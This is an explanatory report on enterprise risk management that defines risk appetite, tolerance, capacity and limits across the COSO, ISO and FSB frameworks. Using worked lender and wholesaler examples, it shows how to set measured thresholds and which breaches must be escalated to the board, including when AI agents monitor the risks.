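# Risk appetite, risk tolerance and escalation to the board when AI monitors enterprise risks

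## What risk appetite, risk tolerance and risk capacity mean

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of managing risks to an organisation's objectives across the whole organisation, instead of leaving each department to manage its own. A company that practises ERM decides how much risk it will take to pursue its aims, measures how much it is carrying, and refers excessive risks to someone with the authority to decide what to do about them. Software, including AI systems, can now do much of the measuring. But comparing a measurement with a threshold is only useful if everyone agrees what the threshold means, and the main frameworks disagree about that.

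The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supply most of the vocabulary. COSO is an American private-sector group sponsored by five associations of accountants, finance executives or internal auditors. It published its first enterprise risk management (ERM) framework in 2004. The current edition, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), ties risk to the choice of strategy and treats ERM as a set of practices, not as a department or a checklist. ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, publishes guidelines on managing risk, ISO 31000, and a separate vocabulary, ISO 31073, which replaced the 2009 ISO Guide 73 in 2022. ISO still offers the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 in its catalogue entry for the new vocabulary, *Risk management* (2022). The standards catalogue Genorma lists a preliminary ISO work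 item to revise the vocabulary, so those definitions may change.

Neither framework is law. COSO describes itself as a voluntary private-sector organisation, and ISO standards are voluntary. BSI's *Risk management* (2022), the British edition of the ISO vocabulary, warns that following a British Standard gives no immunity from legal obligations. A statute, regulator or contract can oblige a company to follow one of these texts, and is then the source of the duty.

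The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of financial regulators, wrote its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) mainly for institutions large enough to endanger the financial system if they fail. It asked national supervisors to take steps to see that firms meet the principles. Large banks therefore face them as a supervisory expectation, while companies outside the financial sector can ignore them.

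### The terms at work in one business

Suppose a wholesaler with sales of £50 million a year lets restaurants pay thirty days after delivery, and some never pay. Without credit checks, it would lose perhaps £1.5 million a year. With credit checks and some insurance, it expects to lose about £500,000. That £500,000 is its **residual risk**, the risk that remains after management has acted to make a loss less likely or less severe.

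The board wants to win newly opened restaurants as customers and knows that many of them fail. It is willing to lose around 1% of sales, or £500,000, to get that growth, but it will not sell on credit to anyone who has defaulted before. This is its **risk appetite**, the types and amount of risk it will take to pursue its objectives. A £5,000 loss to a known defaulter would fall outside the appetite because of its type, even in a good year.

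Bad debts fluctuate from year to year, so the board does not want to hear about every bad month. Its **risk tolerance** is the variation it accepts around the £500,000, up to £750,000.

**Risk capacity** is the largest loss the wholesaler could bear. A loss of £2 million would break a condition of its bank loan, and the bank could demand its money back. That figure follows from the loan agreement and the company's cash position, not from a target anyone chose, and it would change if either the agreement or the cash position did.

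Finally, the finance director sets **limits** by splitting the £500,000 equally among four sales regions and telling each manager to keep bad debts under £125,000. If one region exceeds its limit but the other three have few bad debts, the company as a whole can still be within its appetite. The FSB's principles allow a bank to raise one business line's limit, for instance by cutting risk in another, so long as the total stays within what the bank has agreed to take. A limit breach can therefore happen without an appetite breach, although it is often an early sign of one.

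Real companies do not always leave such a comfortable gap between appetite and capacity. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), a paper commissioned by COSO, describes a defence contractor that staked its survival on developing a new kind of military truck. Without a new government order, it would have gone out of business. The board had debated the matter over many meetings, and investors knew about the risk (the stock dropped to historic lows). The people responsible had knowingly set the company's appetite as high as its capacity.

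Another company in the same paper ignored many health and safety rules because the fines cost less than compliance. It had a large appetite for fines and could afford them, but it failed to appreciate that the government could shut it down. It had measured its risk capacity in money when the constraint that mattered was legal. The FSB's definition of capacity avoids this mistake, at least for financial firms, because it includes technical infrastructure, staff expertise, and obligations to depositors and other customers as well as capital and liquidity.

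### The definitions side by side

The table shows how each framework treats the four terms that cause confusion. Residual risk causes little confusion because ISO and COSO users mean much the same by it.

| | Appetite | Tolerance | Capacity | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSO ERM framework, 2017 | Types and amount of risk, broadly stated, that an organisation will accept in pursuit of value | Boundaries of acceptable variation in performance against business objectives | In Rittenberg and Martens: the amount of risk the entity is able to support | Appetite guides decisions "rather than specifying a limit" |
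| ISO 31000, 2018 | No definition; organisations specify how much and what type of risk they may take | No definition | No definition | No definition; it works with "risk criteria" |
| ISO vocabulary (Guide 73, then ISO 31073) | Amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain | Readiness to bear the risk left after treatment, in order to reach objectives | No definition | No definition |
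| Financial Stability Board, 2013 | Total level and types of risk a firm will assume, within its capacity | Avoids the term | Most risk a firm can assume, on current resources, before it breaches its constraints | Quantitative measures that share out the total among business lines, legal entities and risk categories |

ISO 31000 avoids the disputed words by taking a more general approach, in which an organisation should decide how much risk it may take relative to its objectives and then define its risk criteria. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of the current vocabulary, defines these as the "terms of reference against which the significance of risk is evaluated". Criteria can come from the organisation's objectives, its circumstances, or laws and policies. The wholesaler's £500,000, its £750,000 and its rule about past defaulters are all risk criteria. Informa Connect's *What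 is risk appetite and how does it differ from risk tolerance?* similarly treats appetite and tolerance, from a practitioner's perspective, as ways of judging whether a level of risk is acceptable. This approach spares a company much argument about words, but a criterion doesn't specify who has to act when a risk fails to meet it, so the company has to add that.

COSO has changed its position on whether risk appetite is a limit. In 2012 Rittenberg and Martens wrote that appetite "sets a limit beyond which additional risk should not be taken". In the 2017 framework, appetite guides risk-based decisions "rather than specifying a limit", as quoted in *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), COSO's most recent paper on putting the framework into practice. The idea behind the change is that appetite should help people choose between strategies before they commit, which a number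 on a dashboard cannot do. COSO made a similar point in its 2020 guidance, according to FM magazine's *COSO provides new guidance on risk appetite* (2020): appetite is "much more than a metric".

The FSB asks for a written statement that sets the maximum level of risk at which the firm is willing to operate, both overall and for each material risk. Read literally, this puts a limit inside the appetite statement, which COSO's 2017 wording avoids.

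In practice the difference is smaller than the wording suggests. Luttenton and colleagues quote the line about limits, then complain that most appetite statements are too abstract to use. They want the board to endorse boundaries and management to turn them into thresholds that trigger specific actions. In one of their examples, a bank moving into higher-yield lending sets an acceptable level of losses relative to return, monitors early missed payments, and tightens its lending if they rise out of range. So a company that follows COSO also ends up with numerical thresholds, but they sit one level below the appetite statement, and managers can revise them without reopening the strategy.

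### Two meanings of tolerance

The more serious conflict is over tolerance, because two companies can use the word for lines that do opposite jobs.

COSO treats risk tolerance as the acceptable variation in performance. Rittenberg and Martens give the example of a company that makes engineered wood products and aims for no more than one flaw per 1,000 board feet. Production staff may accept up to 1.5 flaws, without consulting a director, if cheaper materials save at least 10% of cost. Management sets tolerances for each unit, measured in the same terms as the objective, to give people some flexibility. Staying within them helps to keep the whole organisation within its risk appetite. On this reading, a unit exceeds its tolerance first, when the organisation may still be well within its appetite, and exceeding the appetite is more serious.

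Many practitioners reverse the order. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2025) published a sample dashboard for staff attrition, with made-up figures and red lines at 2% and 5%. The band between the lines is the tolerance that the board has approved in advance, so crossing either line goes beyond what the board agreed to. The lower line is there because too little attrition can also be a risk. Company directors talk about tolerance this way too. NACD, the American directors' association, reported on a discussion whose participants agreed that boards should discuss the company's "tolerance levels" for downside risk.

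Even the 2012 COSO paper has an example that fits the second pattern better than the first. A financial company wants losses on impaired loans to stay at or below 0.25% of its loan book, and it expects significant remediation if they pass 0.28%. The appetite is 0.25%, and the tolerance lies outside it, at 0.28%. The formal definition describes tolerance as variation in performance, but the 0.28% figure looks much more like a ceiling.

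Other sources use these terms inconsistently. The University of Illinois' *Enterprise Risk Management Glossary* defines appetite as an organisation's "tolerance for risk", which treats the two as synonyms. Internal Auditor (2018) described tolerance as what an organisation can cope with at a more granular level, which is close to capacity. The magazine also remarked on how much confusion there was about the terms. In 2011 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, asked boards to approve a single "risk appetite and tolerance statement" for operational risk (quoted in the book chapter *Risk Appetite*). Two years later the FSB dropped "tolerance" and kept only appetite and limits, noting that authors use the three terms with slightly different meanings.

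The ISO vocabulary falls between the two camps. It defines risk tolerance as readiness to bear the risk left after treatment, which is nearer to a ceiling than to a variance in a sales target, but the definition does not include a measured level. Norman Marks, a writer on risk management, prefers ISO's definitions of risk appetite and risk tolerance to COSO's in *Risk Appetite*, a review that otherwise praises the 2012 paper.

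These differences in definition determine who has to respond to an alert. Suppose the wholesaler's bad debts reach £800,000 and a monitoring system reports them as "outside tolerance". If management set the £750,000 threshold as a working allowance for the credit department, the alert goes to the credit manager, who tightens terms and mentions it in the next quarterly report. If the board set the threshold as the most it would accept, the manager has no power to let the company stay above it, and the board or someone acting for it has to decide what to do. The software's calculation is correct in both cases, but if the company misinterprets the threshold, either the directors spend their time on routine variances or a serious excess goes no further than the credit manager.

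In the rest of this report, *risk tolerance* has its broad sense of the variation an organisation will accept around its appetite or objectives. A *tolerance ceiling* is the outer edge of that variation, the measured level above which the organisation will not operate without a decision by the board or its delegate (a committee or executive to whom the board has given that decision). A *tolerance breach* is a measurement above the ceiling. Thresholds that managers set for their own units, like the wood company's 1.5 flaws, are operating limits, and a measurement that crosses one is escalated to the manager who set it.

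This choice departs from COSO's formal definition and may jar people trained on it. The ceiling sense is still better for discussing escalation because it attaches a decision-maker to a number. It also suggests how to read a real company's policy, where a line's label is poor evidence of what the line means. The meaning depends on who approved the line and who has to decide what to do once the company crosses it.

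### Who sets the lines and who watches them

The board of directors oversees the organisation and answers for it to shareholders or, in a charity or public body, to their equivalents. The frameworks give the board slightly different roles in setting risk appetite. Under COSO, management proposes the appetite and the board reviews it, challenges it and concurs. In some firms, senior management approves the appetite statement and the board only "receives" or "notes" it. The FSB observed that boards tend to understand the statement better when they approve it themselves, so it asks them to approve both the statement and the framework. It also encourages supervisors to read board minutes for signs that approval was a formality.

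After that, the board compares the firm's actual risks with what it agreed to, and holds the chief executive responsible for making sure breaches reach the right people. Many boards hand the detailed work to a risk committee, a small group of directors who meet more often and read the longer papers. A committee has only the powers that the board or the law has given it, so some can settle a breach themselves while others can only advise. There is no standard model. COSO published twelve principles of board oversight in 2026, but they do not prescribe a single form of governance (Lamb, 2026, *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance*). Some countries put oversight in a separate supervisory board with no executives on it.

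Management runs the business and takes the risks. The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer draft the risk appetite together and translate it into limits for each business line. The head of each line is accountable for its risks. ISO calls such a person a *risk owner*, meaning a person or entity with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. A regional sales manager who answers for bad debts but cannot refuse an order lacks the authority this definition requires.

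The risk function, under the chief risk officer where there is one, checks the business lines' figures independently. The FSB tells business managers to cooperate with the risk function, not to interfere with it, and to report limit breaches promptly to the chief risk officer and senior management. It tells the chief risk officer to report to the chief executive and the board any material breach that puts the firm at risk of exceeding its risk appetite. The board therefore does not hear of every breach, and someone has to judge which ones matter to the whole firm.

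Internal auditors test whether these arrangements work, including whether people identify and escalate breaches, and report their findings to the board and senior management. They do not set limits or manage exposures. If they helped decide how to respond to a breach, they would later have to audit their own decision.

These roles are designed for a large firm. The wholesaler probably has a finance director who does the risk work between other tasks, and nobody independent to check it. Luttenton and colleagues wrote part of their paper for this kind of organisation. Their imaginary risk manager has about five hours a week for ERM, and the director who reads the results has fifteen minutes.

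That shortage of hours is one reason to monitor risks with software. The same paper suggests automating the weekly scan for changes with alerts, or with AI that summarises incident notes and customer complaints. An *AI risk-monitoring agent* is an AI system that gathers data, assesses risks against thresholds, and can report or act through other software. At the wholesaler, an ordinary alert would only compare total bad debts with the £750,000 ceiling. An agent might go through the sales ledger every night, find that three restaurants with overdue bills share an owner, and estimate how much their failure would add to the year's bad debts. It could then compare the result with the ceiling and write to the finance director. If the company had given it permission, it might also stop new credit orders from those three customers until someone had looked at the case.

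## How appetite becomes measured bands and ceilings

The wholesaler's board could state its appetite in pounds because bad debts are measured in pounds, but most appetite statements begin as sentences. A consumer lender might write that it will accept more late payments than its competitors so that it can lend to people with short credit histories, as long as those loans stay profitable and the lender can always repay its own funders. Two managers could read that and disagree about whether last month was acceptable, and monitoring software would have nothing to compare the loan book with, so the lender needs numbers. How it sets them determines how often it will receive an alarm and how much time it will have to respond.

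### From a sentence to four numbers

The lender starts by choosing a *key risk indicator*, a measure that shows how large a risk is or how it is changing. It picks the share of its loans that are more than 30 days late. Boultwood and Duncan (2025), in *ERM and Risk Appetite*, prefer forward-looking indicators but concede that many organisations have only backward-looking ones. The late-loan rate counts payments that borrowers have already missed, but it also gives some notice of losses, because lenders usually wait months before writing a loan off. To look further ahead, the lender could build a statistical model that predicts late payments from unemployment and interest rates. It would have to keep the model up to date, and managers would find it easier to dispute a forecast than a count of late loans.

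Even a simple indicator needs a careful definition. Suppose the lender has 100,000 loans and 3,400 are late, a rate of 3.4%. If it makes 20,000 new loans this month, none of them can be 30 days late yet, so the rate falls to 2.8% although the same 3,400 borrowers are still behind. Writing off old loans or giving struggling borrowers a new payment date also lowers the rate. These actions may all be honest, but the lender should decide in advance whether it counts loans or money, and how it treats new, rescheduled and written-off loans, because people will look for a favourable definition once the rate gets near a limit.

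The next step is to find the baseline, the indicator's normal level. Suppose the rate has averaged 2.0% over three years and has stayed between 1.7% and 2.3% in ordinary months. A limit of 1.5% would put the lender in breach on the first day, and people soon ignore a constant alarm. *Guidelines on Risk Appetite Statements* (2025), voluntary guidance for UN bodies from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, advises organisations to look at current data before setting thresholds and to choose levels they can achieve with the staff and money they have. But a baseline records what the company has been doing, which may have been too risky, and three good years for the economy will make 2.0% look more normal than it is. The guidelines suggest writing down current practice first, if necessary, and moving towards the desired practice later.

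The lender can then set its thresholds, most easily by starting with the highest. At 6.0% it would breach the terms of its own borrowing, so that is its capacity. The board sets the tolerance ceiling at 4.0%, which leaves room for the rate to keep rising while people respond. At 3.0% the loans only just earn the return the board wanted, so that is the appetite limit. The early-warning trigger is 2.5%, slightly above the rate in any ordinary month.

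| Loans over 30 days late | Status |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.5% | Within appetite |
| Above 2.5%, up to 3.0% | Early warning |
| Above 3.0%, up to 4.0% | Outside appetite but within tolerance |
| Above 4.0%, up to 6.0% | Tolerance breach |
| Above 6.0% | Capacity breach |
| No reliable figure | Not measurable |

A rate of 2.7% is still inside the appetite, so an early warning is only a reason to investigate. The last row covers missing figures, which shouldn't be treated as low ones. If the payment system fails in March, the lender shouldn't carry February's status forward as though it had checked.

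The gaps between the lines should depend on how fast the risk moves and how slowly the company responds. Suppose the rate can rise by 0.2 percentage points a month. The lender needs a month to agree on tighter lending rules, and the rules take another four months to affect the rate because existing loans keep turning late. Over those five months, the rate could rise by about one point. To stay under 4.0%, the lender has to start responding by the time the rate reaches 3.0%, its appetite limit. The trigger at 2.5% gives it another two and a half months to find out what is wrong. If the response took eight months, a warning at 2.5% would come too late.

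Triggers don't have to be numerical. The UN board's examples include negative media reports and a significant change in the operating environment.

Finally, the indicator needs an owner and a review date. Here the owner is the head of lending rather than the analyst who compiles the figure, because the head of lending can change the lending rules. The UN board suggests reviewing the appetite statement every year or after a major change in the organisation. This lender reviews its thresholds every January.

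### Reading the indicator

Suppose the rate reaches 3.4%. A dashboard might show that the lender has used 85% of its ceiling (3.4 ÷ 4.0), but that figure is measured from zero, and the rate was never likely to be that low. The lender has used 70% of the room between its usual 2.0% and the ceiling, and 57% of its capacity. The dashboard can show any of these figures, as long as the label makes clear which it is and nobody switches between them from one quarter to the next.

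The direction in which the rate is moving matters at least as much as its current level. If the rate is 3.4% and rising by 0.2 points a month, it will reach the 4.0% ceiling in (4.0 − 3.4) ÷ 0.2 = 3 months, and a board that meets quarterly may have only one meeting before then. A lender whose rate is 3.4% and falling has the same status and is also at 85% of the ceiling, but it has a much smaller problem. The three-month estimate assumes a steady rise. With monthly rises of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points, the rate would be 4.3% by the end of the third month.

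So far the lender has known the true rate. Now suppose that outside firms collect the payments and keep inconsistent records, so each month the lender checks a random sample of 10,000 loans rather than all of them. The rate in a sample will usually differ slightly from the true rate, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. For a true rate near 4%, it is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

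A reading of 3.9% is under the 4.0% ceiling, but its 95% confidence interval (about two standard errors either side) runs from 3.5% to 4.3%. If the lender has no other information, it should assume about a 30% chance that the true rate is already above the ceiling. The software would compare the reading with the ceiling correctly and report "outside appetite but within tolerance", but that status would be wrong if the true rate were above 4.0%.

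Larger samples reduce the error only slowly, since halving it takes 40,000 loans, so the lender needs a rule for doubtful readings. To avoid missing a breach, it can act at 3.7%, because a true rate of 4.0% would produce a higher reading than that about 94% of the time. To be fairly sure of a breach before alerting anyone, it has to wait for about 4.3%. Both rules are reasonable, but their thresholds are 0.6 percentage points apart, and the whole band between the appetite limit and the ceiling is only 1.0 point wide. A data team could easily pick one by default, but whoever set the ceiling should choose, because the choice in effect moves the ceiling.

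Sampling error makes the trend even less reliable. The difference between two consecutive readings has a standard error of about 0.26 points, so a rise of 0.2 in a single month could easily be chance. The slope of a line fitted to six months of readings is much more reliable, with a standard error of only about 0.04 points a month.

Readings near a line also make the status switch back and forth. If the true rate stays at 3.8% all year, each monthly sample has about a 15% chance of exceeding 4.0%, and the chance of at least one false breach in twelve months is about 85%. A *persistence rule* requires the reading to stay over the line for some time before the status changes. If the lender waits for two consecutive readings above 4.0%, the chance of a false breach during the year falls to about 20%. The lender can also set a rule for returning to "within tolerance", such as requiring two readings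 below 3.8% first.

Waiting for a second high reading delays the response by a month when the breach is real, and the rate may rise another 0.2 points in that time. The lender can reduce the effect of the delay by telling the head of lending at the first high reading and changing the status at the second. It shouldn't wait for a second reading if the rate has reached the capacity line or if it has counted every loan. A full count has no sampling error, so 4.1% is a breach even if the next month's count is 3.9%.

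### Scales, hard limits and stoplights

Many risks have no convenient measure like a late-loan rate, so many organisations use a scale of words for them. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recommends a scale with three to five points. The World Health Organization's scale runs from "averse" through "minimal" and "cautious" to "open", while the World Food Programme's has three levels, the highest of which is "risk hungry". The labels have little effect until the organisation attaches consequences to them. For example, it might require more checks and a more senior signature for areas at the bottom of the scale than for those at the top.

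In 2014, one UN organisation set a risk appetite for each of three broad categories: strategic, operational and financial. Its member states understood the statement, but how it applied to the organisation's work was unclear. A second version in 2019 covered more, but managers still struggled to use it. In 2022 the organisation set a separate appetite for each strategic objective, and managers could then plan their work around it.

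Another UN organisation expressed the acceptable range for each category of risk as scores on a 25-point scale, so that local offices could check whether a risk was inside it. Such scores usually multiply a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. A frequent nuisance (5 × 2) and a rare but serious accident (2 × 5) therefore both score 10, though a board might view them very differently. Luttenton and colleagues object that multiplying likelihood by impact approximates the expected loss, whereas many board decisions depend on how bad the unexpected loss could be. They also describe teams that negotiate their scores down to move a risk out of the red corner of the chart. A limit of 12 on such a scale is therefore much easier to get around than a limit of 4.0%, even though it looks as exact.

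Limits also differ in how strict they are. The UN board distinguishes soft limits, which prompt a review, from hard limits, which an organisation should not exceed except in extraordinary circumstances. The lender's 2.5% and 3.0% limits are soft, and its 4.0% limit is hard. The lender's systems can enforce a £20,000 cap on loans by refusing every application above it, but they can't directly enforce the 4.0% limit because borrowers decide whether to pay. A hard limit on an outcome therefore commits the company to a response when the limit is reached, such as stopping new loans or getting a decision from the board. It works best alongside hard limits on things the company controls.

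Luttenton and colleagues describe a deliberately simple "stoplight" dashboard designed by a chief risk officer they interviewed. It ties red, yellow and green to measurable appetite thresholds and shows how far conditions have drifted from the target. The risk officer and the board agreed beforehand on how to escalate when a light changed. The measure of drift matters because three colours have to cover six statuses. If the lender marks everything from 2.5% to 4.0% yellow, the colour alone doesn't distinguish 2.6% from 3.9%.

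The same paper finds that many teams struggle most with committing to any threshold, because the person who names a limit may turn out to be wrong. It recommends treating thresholds as working hypotheses by writing down the assumptions, running the thresholds for one cycle, and adjusting them without blaming anyone. A company can start with five risks, and it should simplify any boundary that a manager can't apply to a real decision in under 60 seconds.

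Treating a threshold as a hypothesis is good advice for the trigger and the appetite limit, where a poor guess mostly causes some false alarms. It is riskier for the ceiling, because if everyone regards 4.0% as a hypothesis, somebody will propose 4.5% in the month the rate hits 4.1%. The UN board accepts that an organisation may sometimes raise a limit after a breach, but not just to avoid acting, and it wants the reasons on record. A fixed review date helps separate recalibration from the response to a breach. The lender can recalibrate the ceiling in January, when the rate is 2.3%, but changing it in the month of a breach is a decision about how to handle that breach, so the people with authority over breaches should make it.

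### When every unit is within its limit

Boultwood and Duncan recommend that each unit adapt the company's appetite statements to local conditions, with its own indicators if necessary. This brings decisions closer to the source of the risk, but every unit can then stay within its limit while the company as a whole exceeds its own.

Suppose the lender has one unit for established customers, with a limit of 3.0%, and another for new borrowers, with a limit of 7.0% because they pay more interest.

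| New borrowers as a share of all loans | Late rate, established customers | Late rate, new borrowers | Late rate, whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 4.2% |

Neither unit's late rate has risen, and both are within their limits in both rows. The company has exceeded its ceiling because its lending grew fastest among new borrowers, who pay late more often. No limit on either unit's late rate can prevent this. The company would have to cap new borrowers at a quarter of all loans, since three quarters at 3.0% and one quarter at 7.0% comes to exactly 4.0%.

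Limits set in money fail in a different way. If three branches may each lend up to £10 million to workers at the same car factory, each can lend £9 million and stay within its limit while the company has £27 million depending on one employer. Units also tend to have bad years at the same time. When ten units' losses each typically vary by £1 million, their combined losses will vary by about £3.2 million if the causes are independent, but by £10 million if one recession hits them all.

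Some risks can't be added up. Luttenton and colleagues give the example of an airline facing volatile fuel prices and shortages of crew and available aircraft. Cutting flights to match the available crew reduces revenue, while delaying maintenance keeps aircraft flying but makes a failure more likely. Each department may rate its own problem as medium. Luttenton and colleagues recommend naming one person to coordinate across departments and agreeing on shared triggers. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much of one risk the airline should accept to reduce another.

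### Appetite as an acceptance set

Mathematical finance can describe a limit on several risks at once with an *acceptance set*, which *Risk Measures on Lipschitz Spaces* (2026) defines as the set of all financial positions that count as acceptable. For a lender with one indicator, the set is every late-loan rate from zero to 4.0%. With several indicators, it becomes a region with a boundary.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use this idea to write a risk appetite statement for AI agents that act on a company's behalf. (Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own.) In their main example, an agent serves customers, and each session can lose money, expose data or break compliance rules. They decline to convert the three harms into a single unit. The company's position is acceptable if it meets two kinds of condition:

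- For each harm, the *expected shortfall* must not exceed an appetite set for that harm. Expected shortfall is the average over the worst cases, here the worst 1% of sessions. The appetite for financial loss is $2,500.
- The probability of an irreversible catastrophe, such as a large transfer that nobody can recall, must not exceed 1 in 1,000 per session.

The measure averages over the worst cases because an ordinary average can hide a few terrible sessions. A percentile, the other common choice, doesn't show how bad the cases beyond it are, and the percentile for two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate percentiles.

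The first kind of condition is soft, meaning the company may trade one harm against another within its appetites. Finance would own the limit on money, the security chief the limit on data, and the compliance department the third. None of them alone can accept more data exposure in return for smaller financial losses, so an enterprise risk committee or the board decides on that trade. The limit on catastrophes is hard in a stronger sense than the UN board's limit, because no reduction in other harms can justify an exception.

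Writing appetite this way lets a company check whether it can stay within an appetite before approving it. Suppose a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is then at least $50,000 × 0.59, or nearly $30,000, compared with an appetite of $2,500. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no amount of human review or reversing of transactions can close that gap. The company would have to take away the agent's ability to make such transfers. The proof assumes that reviewers can't stop the catastrophic action in time, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if reviewers sometimes can. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate the real ones. Still, the multiplication takes a minute and could keep a board from approving an appetite that the company can't stay within.

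The model also shows how much each limit costs. In one run, the limit on financial loss already required so much prevention that adding the hard limit on catastrophes did not raise the cost. According to the paper, that result depends on the numbers chosen, but a committee would want to know how much each of its limits adds to the cost.

A strict-sounding limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 sessions still allows about 100 catastrophes over 100,000 sessions. Nagaraj and Lee therefore propose one acceptance set for a single session and another for the whole fleet of agents. Agents built on the same underlying model tend to fail together, so by their account a company gains almost nothing from spreading the work among more of them.

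### The case against appetite

Norman Marks preferred ISO's definition of risk appetite to COSO's, but he thinks the concept itself is flawed. In *Risk Appetite & Common Sense*, he writes that he has never understood how anyone can have an "amount" of risk, when the total would have to include employee safety, currency movements, information security and much else. He once advised a charity that sends people into war zones. The chair of its audit committee wanted to know what its risk appetite should be and whether the charity was exceeding it. Marks could not see how to add possible deaths in Gaza, Yemen and Sudan to the possible theft of food supplies, or how the answer would help anyone decide when to bring the staff home.

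He also objects that a fixed appetite ignores reward. Someone who would not bet $50 to win $50 might bet it to win $1 million. Marks (2021) complains in *Another Look at Risk Appetite* that phrases such as "a low tolerance for compliance risk" don't affect any decision. Companies used credit limits, trading limits and rules on who may sign a contract to restrain their managers long before anyone talked about appetite. If Marks had to write an appetite statement, he would go through each area of risk, point to the policies and limits that apply, and explain how the company handles exceptions.

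Others share his doubts. A blog post published by SAP (2016) rejects the kind of figure the lender uses. It discusses a credit union in a COSO draft that sets a target for loan losses, and argues that the amount a company is willing to lose is at best one factor in deciding whether to accept a risk. Sidorenko, who runs a training firm called Risk Academy, calls risk appetite nonsense, but only for companies outside finance. *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'* (Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu, 2019) treats appetite as a metaphor and examines whether it achieves nothing, makes matters worse, or endangers something else of value. The paper observes that regulators and professional associations have nonetheless given the concept plenty of support. Marks accepts that, as a result, many firms must have an appetite framework whatever its merits.

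Frank Martens, who co-wrote COSO's 2020 guidance, gave a general defence. Strategic Finance's *COSO issues new risk appetite guidance* quotes him as saying that organisations take risk to succeed but that "risk can't go unchecked". Marks would agree, but this doesn't answer his point about adding up unlike things.

A better answer is that the lender never needs the total. It has a limit for late loans and can set others for cash and data security without adding them together. Marks's list of useful controls includes limits on credit, and the UN board concedes that a formal appetite statement is not essential. The two sides may be converging, since Risk Academy's *More great risk stuff from COSO!* praises the 2026 COSO paper, in particular for explaining that the level of a risk is not a single point. The objection still applies to companies that publish one overall figure or describe their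 appetite only in adjectives.

The objection about reward is harder to dismiss. If the board chose 3.0% when its loans paid 9% interest, that limit may be too strict now that they pay 12%. The lender could allow for this by setting its appetite limit as losses relative to return, as the bank in COSO's example does. But in Marks's wager, a bigger prize is a good reason to bet, yet the stake is still $50 and no easier to lose. Likewise, higher interest doesn't change the funding agreement that the lender would break at 6.0%.

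Marks thinks a company should exceed its limits when the reward justifies it. The lender's ceiling allows for that, because the board can weigh the extra interest and decide to operate at 4.5% for a while. The rate just can't drift that high without the board's decision.

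## Which statuses require the board to act

Of the six statuses, only a tolerance breach and a capacity breach always require a decision by the board or someone it has authorised. When a risk is outside appetite but within tolerance, a senior executive can normally decide what to do and then tell the board. The risk owner handles an early warning. When a risk is "not measurable", the missing figure could be anything, so who should act depends on how close the risk was to the ceiling at its last measurement.

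The details in the table are a synthesis, and a company could reasonably choose other job titles or deadlines. A dagger (†) marks a point based on a published text for financial firms, either the Financial Stability Board's principles or the standards for large American banks described below. Companies can set everything else in their own policies, and outside finance they can usually set the points with daggers too.

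| Status | Who hears of it | Who decides | How soon | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within appetite | Risk owner and risk function | Risk owner | Normal reporting cycle | Informed in a regular report, at least quarterly† |
| Early warning | Risk owner, risk function and the head of the business line | Risk owner | Investigation starts within days | Informed in the regular report† |
| Outside appetite but within tolerance | Chief executive and chief risk officer; the board promptly if the breach is material† | A senior executive, who sets a plan and a date for getting back | Plan within about two weeks | Informed; consulted if the plan may not work in time |
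| Tolerance breach | Chief executive and board†; at a bank, also the supervisor if the breach is serious† | Board or its delegate | Containment the same day, decision within about a week | Must decide |
| Capacity breach | The whole board†, the supervisor if there is one†, and anyone with a legal or contractual right to notice | Full board, often with the consent of a funder or regulator | Same day | Must decide |
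| Not measurable | Risk owner, risk function and whoever runs the data | Whoever would decide at the worst status that is still plausible | Before the last good reading is too old to rely on | Informed; must decide if the risk may be above the ceiling |

The daggers all concern who hears about a risk. Regulators have written a good deal about that and much less about who must decide what to do. The Financial Stability Board asks a bank's board to discuss breaches and make sure someone takes appropriate action. A board could do both and still leave the decision to the chief executive.

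The words "must decide" in the table therefore come from the company's own definition of its ceiling. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination notes that some writers treat tolerance similarly, as limits "beyond which the organisation will not move without prior board approval".

### The lender at four readings

The consumer lender from the previous section has an early-warning trigger at 2.5%, an appetite limit at 3.0%, a ceiling at 4.0% and a capacity of 6.0%. Suppose it counts every loan, so there is no sampling error.

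At 2.7%, the head of lending looks for the cause. If a price-comparison website has been sending applicants who rarely repay, the head of lending can drop it without asking anyone. The directors read about it in the next quarterly report.

At 3.4%, the chief executive agrees a plan with the head of lending and tells the board. Whether the directors need to do more depends on the trend. The lender needs about five months to bring the rate under control. If the rate is rising by 0.2 points a month, it will be about 4.4% by then, so management already expects to breach the ceiling. Management should consult the board now, while the directors can still choose between tightening harder and tolerating a temporary breach. If the rate is falling, a line in the report is enough.

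At 4.2%, the chief executive can pause some lending the same afternoon but cannot decide that 4.2% is acceptable. The board or its delegate must make that decision. Unit managers may also miss this breach. In the earlier example of two lending units, the company reached 4.2% while both units were within their own limits, so neither manager had anything to report. Someone therefore has to compare the company's total with its ceiling and be able to report a breach to the board without waiting for a unit manager to raise it.

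At **6.1%**, the lender has broken its funding agreement. The board should meet that day, but it can no longer settle the matter alone, because the funder decides whether to waive the breach or demand its money back. The board could vote to accept a rate of 4.5%, because the ceiling is its own. The directors also need legal advice about whom they are now acting for. In Britain, the Supreme Court confirmed in *BTI v Sequana* (2022) that directors of a company that is insolvent or close to it must consider the interests of its creditors.

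### Why a missing figure is not a green light

If the late-loan figure doesn't arrive and the dashboard goes on showing last month's green, the directors will reasonably assume that someone has checked.

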